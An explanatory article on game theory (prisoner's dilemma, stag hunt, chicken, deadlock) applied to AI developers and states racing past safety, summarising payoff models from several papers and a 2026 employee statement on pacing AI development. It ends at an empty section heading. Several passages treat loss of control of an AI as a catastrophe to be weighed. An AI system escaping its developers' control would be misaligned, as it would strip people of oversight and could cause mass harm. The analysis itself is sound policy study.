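# The Prisoner's Dilemma and Repeated Games as Models of AI Developers Racing Past Safety

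## What is a prisoner's dilemma?

A prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, yet each has good reason not to cooperate whatever the other does. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholars have applied it to problems as different as arms races and the funding of public goods. It has also become the usual explanation for why the companies and governments building advanced artificial intelligence keep going, even though they often say they would slow down if their rivals did.

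An AI developer can choose either *restraint*, which means accepting slower progress for the sake of safety, or *racing*, which means developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety.

### Where the game came from

In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested a prediction of game theory, then a new field. They were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. The theory predicted that players end up at an outcome where neither can gain by changing only their own move. To make the test hard, Flood and Dresher designed a game in which that outcome paid both players poorly. Two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, played it a hundred times for pennies. If they had followed the theory on every play, one would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. Steady cooperation would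 have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents, according to Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993), far from the prediction but well short of full cooperation.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the theory. John Nash, the mathematician whose idea they were testing, disagreed. He replied that a hundred plays between the same two people make one long game, not a hundred separate ones. His point is important for rivals who meet repeatedly.

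A few months later, Albert Tucker, who had supervised Nash's doctorate, made up a story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes each the same offer. In the version told in W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a prisoner who informs on a silent partner goes free while the partner serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. Whatever the partner does, informing shortens a prisoner's own sentence. Tucker's handout of May 1950, which Rasmusen (2005) lists among his sources, was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

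### The game with two AI developers

Now replace the prisoners with two AI developers, A and B. Each chooses restraint or racing without knowing what the other has chosen. Four letters stand for what a developer gets in the four possible outcomes:

- T, the temptation: it races while its rival holds back.
- R, the reward: both hold back.
- P, the punishment: both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff: it holds back while its rival races.

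The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. In this example, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. These numbers measure how much a developer wants each outcome, all things considered, and are not sums of money. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A: racing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

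If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, without needing to know what B wants or will do. Game theorists call a choice that is better for a player whatever the others do a *dominant strategy*. B faces the same payoffs, so racing is B's dominant strategy too. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

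The outcome is also stable because it is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If both developers race, each gets 1, and one that switched to restraint alone would get 0. No other outcome of this game is an equilibrium. If both show restraint, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. The two developers can therefore end up racing even if they both know all the payoffs and agree that joint restraint would be better for both.

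The players in a prisoner's dilemma need not be selfish, because the payoffs represent whatever each player cares about. Two developers that cared only for the good of humanity could still end up racing each other if each believed that the world would be safer with itself in front. When the players meet once, only the ranking of the outcomes matters, as the political scientist Kenneth Oye points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), so racing would still dominate if the 5 were 500. Some writers also require R to be at least the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and that average is 2.5, so the developers could not do better than joint restraint by tossing a coin for the right to race alone.

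AI has more than two developers. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, each player still gains by racing however many others hold back, and all of them would still prefer everyone holding back to everyone racing. But such games differ in how much harm a lone defector does, a difference the philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to. Someone who dodges a tax for clean air enjoys the air for free and hurts the others slightly. A state that keeps its weapons while all the others disarm can leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. The two-player dilemma always has this more harmful form, because a player who holds back alone gets S, which is lower than P, the payoff each gets when both race. The usual fear about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the mental work that people do, has the same form. A developer that worries about a rival reaching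 AGI first is worried that holding back would leave it worse off than if everyone had raced, and hardly at all about the slight harm a free rider does.

### Stag hunt, chicken and deadlock

Reorder the four payoffs and the advice to the players changes, sometimes completely.

In a *stag hunt*, R > T and P > S. The name comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more than the hare, but a hunter who keeps hunting the stag after the other leaves gets nothing.

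| Stag hunt | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A: racing** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither choice dominates, because A does best to hold back if B holds back and to race if B races. The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. Neither developer gains by racing while the other holds back, so the only obstacle to joint restraint is distrust. This is why the game is also called the "assurance game" or "trust dilemma".

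Whether A should hold back depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. If A puts that probability at p, restraint has an expected payoff of 5p, and racing has one of 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint therefore has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds one third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a different example, with R = 4, T and P both 3, and S = 0, for which the same calculation gives a threshold of three quarters. Oye's rule about rankings therefore needs a qualification, because the size of the payoffs can decide whether a stag hunt ends well when a player is unsure what its rival will do.

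In *chicken*, T > R > S > P. Two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. The one who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash.

| Chicken | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A: racing** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, joint racing is the worst outcome for both players, worse even than letting the rival win. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the two equilibria are the outcomes in which one races and the other gives way. The player who seems more willing to risk the worst outcome has an advantage, which is why political scientists often describe nuclear crises as games of chicken. AI development would be a game of chicken if developers believed that an all-out race ends in catastrophe and that losing the race does not.

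In *deadlock*, T > P > R > S. Racing is the dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both players prefer joint racing to joint restraint.

| Deadlock | B: restraint | B: racing |
|---|---|---|
| **A: restraint** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A: racing** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a deadlock, both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma when they race. Oye's example is the Cold War. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, they had nothing to cooperate about. Oye also applies the term to cases in which only one side prefers joint racing. Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside, because the two parties race in both. Oye therefore passes on the advice of another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common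 interest.

Rivals can also rank the outcomes differently, and one developer with prisoner's dilemma payoffs can be enough to prevent joint restraint. Suppose A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt. B prefers to hold back if A does the same. But racing dominates for A, and if B knows this, B races too. Each then gets a payoff of 1, though both prefer joint restraint.

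### What a one-shot game assumes

All these tables describe a *one-shot game*, in which each player chooses only once. RAND, where the dilemma began, has published a version for AI, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). It starts from two countries that each choose between a "Baseline" strategy and an "Accelerated" one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, without knowing what the other has picked. Games like this make three assumptions, and relaxing them has quite different effects.

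Choices are simultaneous when each player decides without knowing the other's decision, even if they decide at different times. In the prisoner's dilemma, letting one developer see the other's choice first changes nothing, since a developer that sees its rival hold back still gets 5 by racing and only 3 by holding back. In the stag hunt, it solves the problem, because once B sees A hold back, B's best reply is to hold back too. In chicken, it rewards whoever commits to racing first.

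The players also have no way to make a binding agreement. They can promise restraint, but a player who breaks the promise while the other keeps it still gets 5. An outside authority can change these payoffs. Suppose a government fines any developer that races, which lowers its payoff by 3. If the other developer shows restraint, racing now yields 2 and restraint yields 3. If the other developer races, racing yields −2 and restraint yields 0. Restraint is now the dominant strategy. States solve many everyday dilemmas this way, by taxing people for public goods that few would pay for voluntarily, but governments that race against each other have no such authority above them.

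Finally, the players never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other for what it did. This assumption looks doubtful for companies that decide again with each new model how much care to take. Repeated play can make restraint worthwhile even when every round has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why people apply it to AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories by an early count and 1,324 by a later one that the blogger Simon Willison quoted. They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune (2026) remarked that these companies normally compete fiercely. The signatories warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need the option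 to buy time. But, they wrote, "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development.

Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The signatories' words support a weaker claim. Pressure not to slow down alone amounts to P > S, meaning that if the others race, it is better to race too. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt or a deadlock. The request for tools to slow down together suggests that the signatories also prefer slowing down together to racing (R > P), at least if the dangers grow, which counts against deadlock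 in their case. But they signed as employees, and their employers may rank the outcomes differently.

The statement leaves open whether T is greater than R, meaning that a developer would rather race alone than hold back along with everyone else, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or less than R, as in a stag hunt. One signatory's reason for signing fits the stag hunt better. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such common knowledge can lead players to cooperate in a stag hunt, where they need only be sure of each other. It does not change anyone's best move in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to hold back. Whether the prisoner's dilemma fits AI development therefore remains to be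 tested by looking at what developers stand to gain and lose, since the fact that they are racing is consistent with several games.

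## Is the race to build advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

People who race may have good reason to, or they may have misjudged their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Although they are playing chess, they are not in a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize should stop. Grace also imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each anxious to get one before its enemies do, though no one knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Seeing other cities do this is not enough reason to join them.

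*To regulate or not* (2019), an early mathematical study of the race, found that individual and common interests conflict only under specific conditions, and that much depends on how soon someone can win. Later models state such conditions explicitly. In most of them, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely and how bad a disaster is compared with the winner's prize.

### A prize for the first and a cost for everyone

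In the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The country that develops it receives A, and the other receives B, the value of using AGI that somebody else developed. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country has a chance x of being first, where x is less than one half. If either country races, both lose c, which covers catastrophes such as new weapons of mass destruction, an AI that nobody controls, or a war between great powers.

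Each country's expected payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

If the rival holds back, racing is better when T > R, which simplifies to (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is how much racing raises a country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. The right side is the danger. If the rival races, both countries face c whether or not the other joins in, so racing is better whenever A > B. Joint restraint always beats joint racing, because they differ only by c.

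The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B). When c is larger, it becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the payoffs of a stag hunt. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the game changes at c = 16.

| Cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Stag hunt |

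The report with "A Prisoner's Dilemma" in its title contains two games. Abraham and colleagues do not say which one the United States and China are in, only that it depends on whether both governments believe the risks outweigh the advantage of being first.

The danger gives a country no reason to hold back once its rival is racing, because the model assumes that one racer causes all the harm and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limits, and changing it produces a different game. Suppose that one racer lowers each country's payoff by 10 and two racers lower it by 30. Now T = 66, R = 60, S = 34 and P = 30. This is chicken, and a country whose rival is determined to race does best to hold back. Abraham and colleagues call chicken unrealistic for AGI, but they reach that conclusion in a model where a second racer adds no harm.

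They also mention that the country in second place might end up better off, for instance by learning from the leader's efforts. If B were greater than A, restraint would be the dominant strategy and there would be no race.

### How much doom makes restraint worthwhile

Abraham and colleagues assume that someone will build AGI, but many of the people who argue about a treaty are considering the possibility that nobody does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would be extremely unstable because each side would be so tempted to break out of it. Hunter Ash added in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear AGI think that building it amounts to using it, so a state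 that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that the mathematics of deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026 on the web forum LessWrong, is a reply to both of them by someone who teaches philosophy. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, so R = 0. If one side builds it, that side wins. If both try, each has an even chance of winning. Either way, there is a probability q that the winner loses control of its AI, and then everyone gets the doom payoff D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets L. The author sets L equal to −W, on the grounds that whatever the winner gains it takes from the loser. This gives:

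- T = (1 − q)W + qD
- R = 0
- P = qD
- S = −(1 − q)W + qD

P is always below R and above S, so the type of game depends on T. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T is positive, which happens only when q is below W/(W + |D|). Above that probability, the game is a stag hunt.

Ash's 50% threshold is right if doom is as bad as winning is good. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The author thinks nine is a conservative figure, since doom means the permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called it "not zero". The author concludes from the companies' own risk estimates that an agreement with China is feasible.

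"Feasible" here means only that joint restraint is one of the stag hunt's two equilibria, and players who do not trust each other enough will end up in the other. The author partly acknowledges how weak this claim is by calling verification and assurance "the hard part".

Restraint has at least as high an expected payoff as racing if a player thinks that its rival will hold back with a probability p of at least (1 − q)W divided by q|D|, where q is the probability of doom. For example, if W = 1, L = −1, D = −9 and q = 20%, then T = −1, P = −1.8 and S = −2.6. Restraint then has an expected payoff of −2.6(1 − p), and racing has one of −p − 1.8(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

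| Probability of doom | T | P | S | Game | Chance that the rival holds back must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | no chance is high enough |
| 12% | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt | 0.81 |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 0.44 |
| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Stag hunt | 0.11 |

A government that puts the chance of doom at 12% and is three-quarters sure that its rival will hold back should race, even though it is in a stag hunt and would prefer joint restraint to any other outcome. The same can happen in the model of Abraham and colleagues. With the numbers used above, a country should hold back only if p is at least 16/c, which is 0.8 when c is 20 and 0.4 when c is 40.

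The post is right that the switch from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma does not depend on L, however terrible losing would be. But fear of losing does raise the trust that restraint requires. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good (L = −5), a player who puts doom at 20% needs p to be at least 0.71 instead of 0.44. People who stress how bad it would be to lose to China may be wrong to call the race a prisoner's dilemma, but they have a good argument for requiring more assurance before they show restraint.

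The ratio of D to W matters even more. A leader who puts the chance of doom at exactly 10% and thinks doom nine times as bad as winning is good would have to be certain that the rival will hold back before doing the same. If the same leader thought doom 99 times as bad, a 9% chance that the rival will hold back would be enough. No experiment can settle the ratio, because it is a judgement about what is worth having and what is worth risking to get it.

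The model also assumes that only the winner's AI is dangerous. In the comments under the post, the author agrees that if a loser's AI could also cause doom, restraint would be best at high levels of risk, whatever the rival did. Game theorists call such a game "harmony".

### The racers' own premises

One can argue for the stag hunt without estimating the probability of doom. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is a terrible idea under two premises that they think anyone who wants the United States to race must accept. One is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every other state. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and put their own survival first. They do not defend these premises, but argue that without them there would be no urgent reason to race.

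They derive three dangers, the most immediate of which is war. An AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage would have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that expected such an AI would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before it was finished. The racing state could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but the project would be too big to hide. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be close and nobody would have enough of a lead to slow down and work on safety.

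Even a state that wins the race may lose control of the AI it has built. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, because other states could keep up if AI improved gradually. But a sudden leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one. An American victory might then end American democracy, which advocates of the race usually say they want to protect.

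Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer joint restraint even to racing alone. They illustrate this with R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one ninth. They infer that verification could be "far from perfect" and still suffice.

That inference depends heavily on R being 10. Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred restraint, and the game would still be a stag hunt. But the required probability would be one half if R were 3, and above 0.9 if R were 2.1. In another example in the same paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge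 that a state that puts survival first will build. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would not build one. The example leaves out war and upheaval at home. Including them would lower that figure, but nobody knows whether it would fall to one ninth.

The danger to democracy should worry citizens and legislators, but rulers who expect to control advanced AI themselves may see that danger as one of the attractions rather than a deterrent.

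### When one side is ahead

The models so far treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state lead. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI perfectly safe but slows it down, or races, which leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W now stands for the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes technological uncertainty. The more uncertain the technology, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

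Take two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) and low uncertainty (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use). Their formulas then give three ranges:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust.
- Above about 8.9, both states pause whatever the other does.

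If one state has enough of a lead to win 88% of the time when both move at the same pace, the same formulas show that the world of Trust disappears. When C is below about 1.4, the follower races because that is its only real chance of winning, and the leader, which would otherwise pause, races in response. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races past it if it can, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 3.6, both pause. A clear lead thus makes joint restraint possible without trust at a much lower cost of catastrophe than parity does (3.6 instead of 8.9). When catastrophe seems less costly than that, the follower prevents joint restraint by racing.

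Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". They argue that it is growing because people increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. It shows that people worry, but not that governments consider a catastrophe several times as bad as winning is good. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary for general readers, sets aside whether the conditions hold today, calling this "a separate question".

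### Do some developers simply prefer to race?

Neither Roussel and colleagues nor Abraham and colleagues can find a deadlock under their normal assumptions, because joint restraint has no downside in either model. Two countries that both hold back have the same chances of winning as two that race, without the danger. They do lose time, but neither model includes that loss.

If, in the example with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, each country loses d under joint restraint, the value of whatever AGI would have brought in the meantime, then R becomes 60 − d, while P is still 60 − c. If d is greater than c, both countries prefer joint racing to joint restraint. With c = 10 and d = 12, for example, T = 66, P = 50, R = 48 and S = 34, which is a deadlock. Someone who thinks that the dangers are modest and that advanced AI will soon cure diseases or make a fortune can consistently prefer joint racing.

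Deadlock can also arise in the LessWrong model if losing is less bad than winning is good. If the loser ends up no worse off than it is today (L = 0) and doom stays at −9, both sides prefer joint racing whenever the probability of doom is below about 5%. The author regards this as a minor complication because the switch to a stag hunt still happens at 10%. But for anyone who thinks doom is improbable, it determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. One commenter on the post observed that for an individual leader, superintelligence might make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A leader who thinks that way may value winning far more than the model allows.

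A race can be a deadlock in each round and a prisoner's dilemma overall. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game with payoffs in each round of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. In any single round, both players do better if both race than if both hold back. But racing also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who always hold back can expect 59 each, while two who always race can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Joint restraint is therefore worth more once the accumulated risk passes about 13%. A company that weighs each new model separately could see nothing wrong with racing, even though it would see a dilemma if it added up the risks over several years.

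Better verification can help in a stag hunt, and penalties for racing can help in a prisoner's dilemma. But in a deadlock, the only remedy is to change what the players believe about the payoffs.

### Whose payoffs?

Much of the disagreement over which game this is arises because people have different players in mind. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, identifies two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Katzke and Futerman's argument concerns only the race between superpowers. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but its rivals won't launch a military attack on its data centres.

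The states may disagree about the danger, and disagreement alone can be enough to start a race. If one country believes that c is 10 in the first table above and the other believes it is 20, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and the second is in a stag hunt. Both will then race if the second knows what the first believes. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries see the risks the same way, and they say that dropping this assumption would change the strategies. Analysts also disagree about which game to start from. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China.

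Companies have a further reason to rank the outcomes differently from the public. In the Time essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) remarked that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to AI. A company also bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose a disaster would reduce a country's payoff by 40, and its leading company counts only a quarter of that loss. With the prizes and chances in the first table, the country is in a stag hunt while the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is weaker for extinction, because the company's shareholders would die too.

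Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also plays a game against the other party, with an election every four years, and that this rewards policies that produce benefits quickly.

Opinions also differ inside the companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a count of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures, which found that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had signed on the first day, based on LinkedIn headcounts. The signatories do not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google, cited in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thinks that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned slowdown would still be better than a panicked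 one. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the statement as companies. That is some evidence against deadlock, though not much, because a company gives up very little today by supporting the development of tools for a future slowdown.

The same two developers can also play different games over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, classifies races for greater capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. Two companies might each want to release a more powerful model first, whatever the other does, but still be willing to adopt a costly security standard if the other does too.

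## How does competition reduce spending on safety?

In a two-by-two game, each developer chooses between restraint and racing, but real developers also decide how much time and computing power to devote to safety, such as how long to test a model before releasing it and how much computing power to use for safety research. Competition can gradually reduce these amounts without any developer deciding to abandon safety.

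### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

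A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies a similar model to companies, suggests that a company might prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first may bring only a modest advantage and a disaster may threaten the wider economy.

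Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If every team chooses s, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth e × s. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The benefit of the cut, εes/μ, equals its cost, ε/n, when

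s = μ/(en).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is then less likely to win. Safety also falls as enmity rises and as μ shrinks. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally capable, and a little recklessness is enough to win.

The result depends on what the teams know about each other. Suppose e = 1 and μ = 2, and teams A and B have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2.

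- If neither team knows any capability, the formula gives s = 1. A wins, and nothing goes wrong.
- If each team knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that number. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.
- If both teams know both capabilities, A knows that it leads by 0.3. Were A to choose a safety level above 0.3, B could cut its own safety far enough to win and still have some chance of success. A therefore goes down to 0.3 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

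The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that the teams might have. With μ = 2 it is:

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing a rival's capability can also make a team more careful. If B's capability were 0.3, A would lead by 1.2 and could be completely safe and still win, but if A knew only its own capability, it would still run a 25% risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found both effects in a model where luck matters more. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and rivals who discover that they are close cut corners. Knowing a rival's capability does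 more harm than good only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues any lead guarantees it.

The 2013 result is therefore a weak argument for secrecy about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can interfere with the trust that agreements need. Their result also doesn't cover information about what rivals are doing, such as whether they are keeping a promise to slow down.

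The finding about enmity is more robust. In the table, halving enmity cuts the risk by more than two fifths in both cases where there is any risk. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging their projects. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than recklessness. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

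### Why more companies can mean more risk

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each company limited resources to divide between speed and safety, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no budget. Spending on speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to bring doom. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous.

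The model also has a critical number of companies, below which a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. For example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the company that builds it and nothing to the others, and doom costs every company 30. If a few careful companies keep the chance of doom at 10%, the winner can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. If a crowded race raises the chance to 40%, the winner can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. But a company that lets a rival win can expect −0.4 × 30 = −12, so it still prefers to win. As Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), companies that would suffer from a catastrophe anyway "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

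This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It would also give them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

In this model, giving companies more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner but does not always make it more dangerous. When there are fewer companies than the critical number, they use part of the extra resources for safety, and the risk of doom falls. When there are more, the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few companies and reduce it in a crowded one. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government would first have to know whether its industry is above or below the critical number, which depends on how much the companies value winning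 and fear doom.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also tests the effect of adding companies, but each extra company brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Every company puts 5% of its computing power into safety, chooses how much to put into making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

| Companies | Share spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
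|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

The middle row is an input to Gan's model. Gan took its figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until three companies would choose 50%. The other rows follow from that choice. They also assume that each company poses less danger as the number of companies grows, so that the total stays the same if their pace does. When Gan instead keeps the danger per company fixed, each company may do less capability research as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case from one company to five. The two papers make different assumptions about resources but agree on the direction of the effect, so the direction is more believable than the particular percentages.

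Companies respond to requirements for more safety work by racing harder, which offsets some of the benefit. If three companies must each spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Companies also speed up when safety techniques improve. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the companies speed up.

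Gan also finds that if all companies published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, because none could get ahead. Revealing who is ahead, by contrast, gives close rivals a reason to cut corners. In practice, however, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### Would a bigger disaster slow the race?

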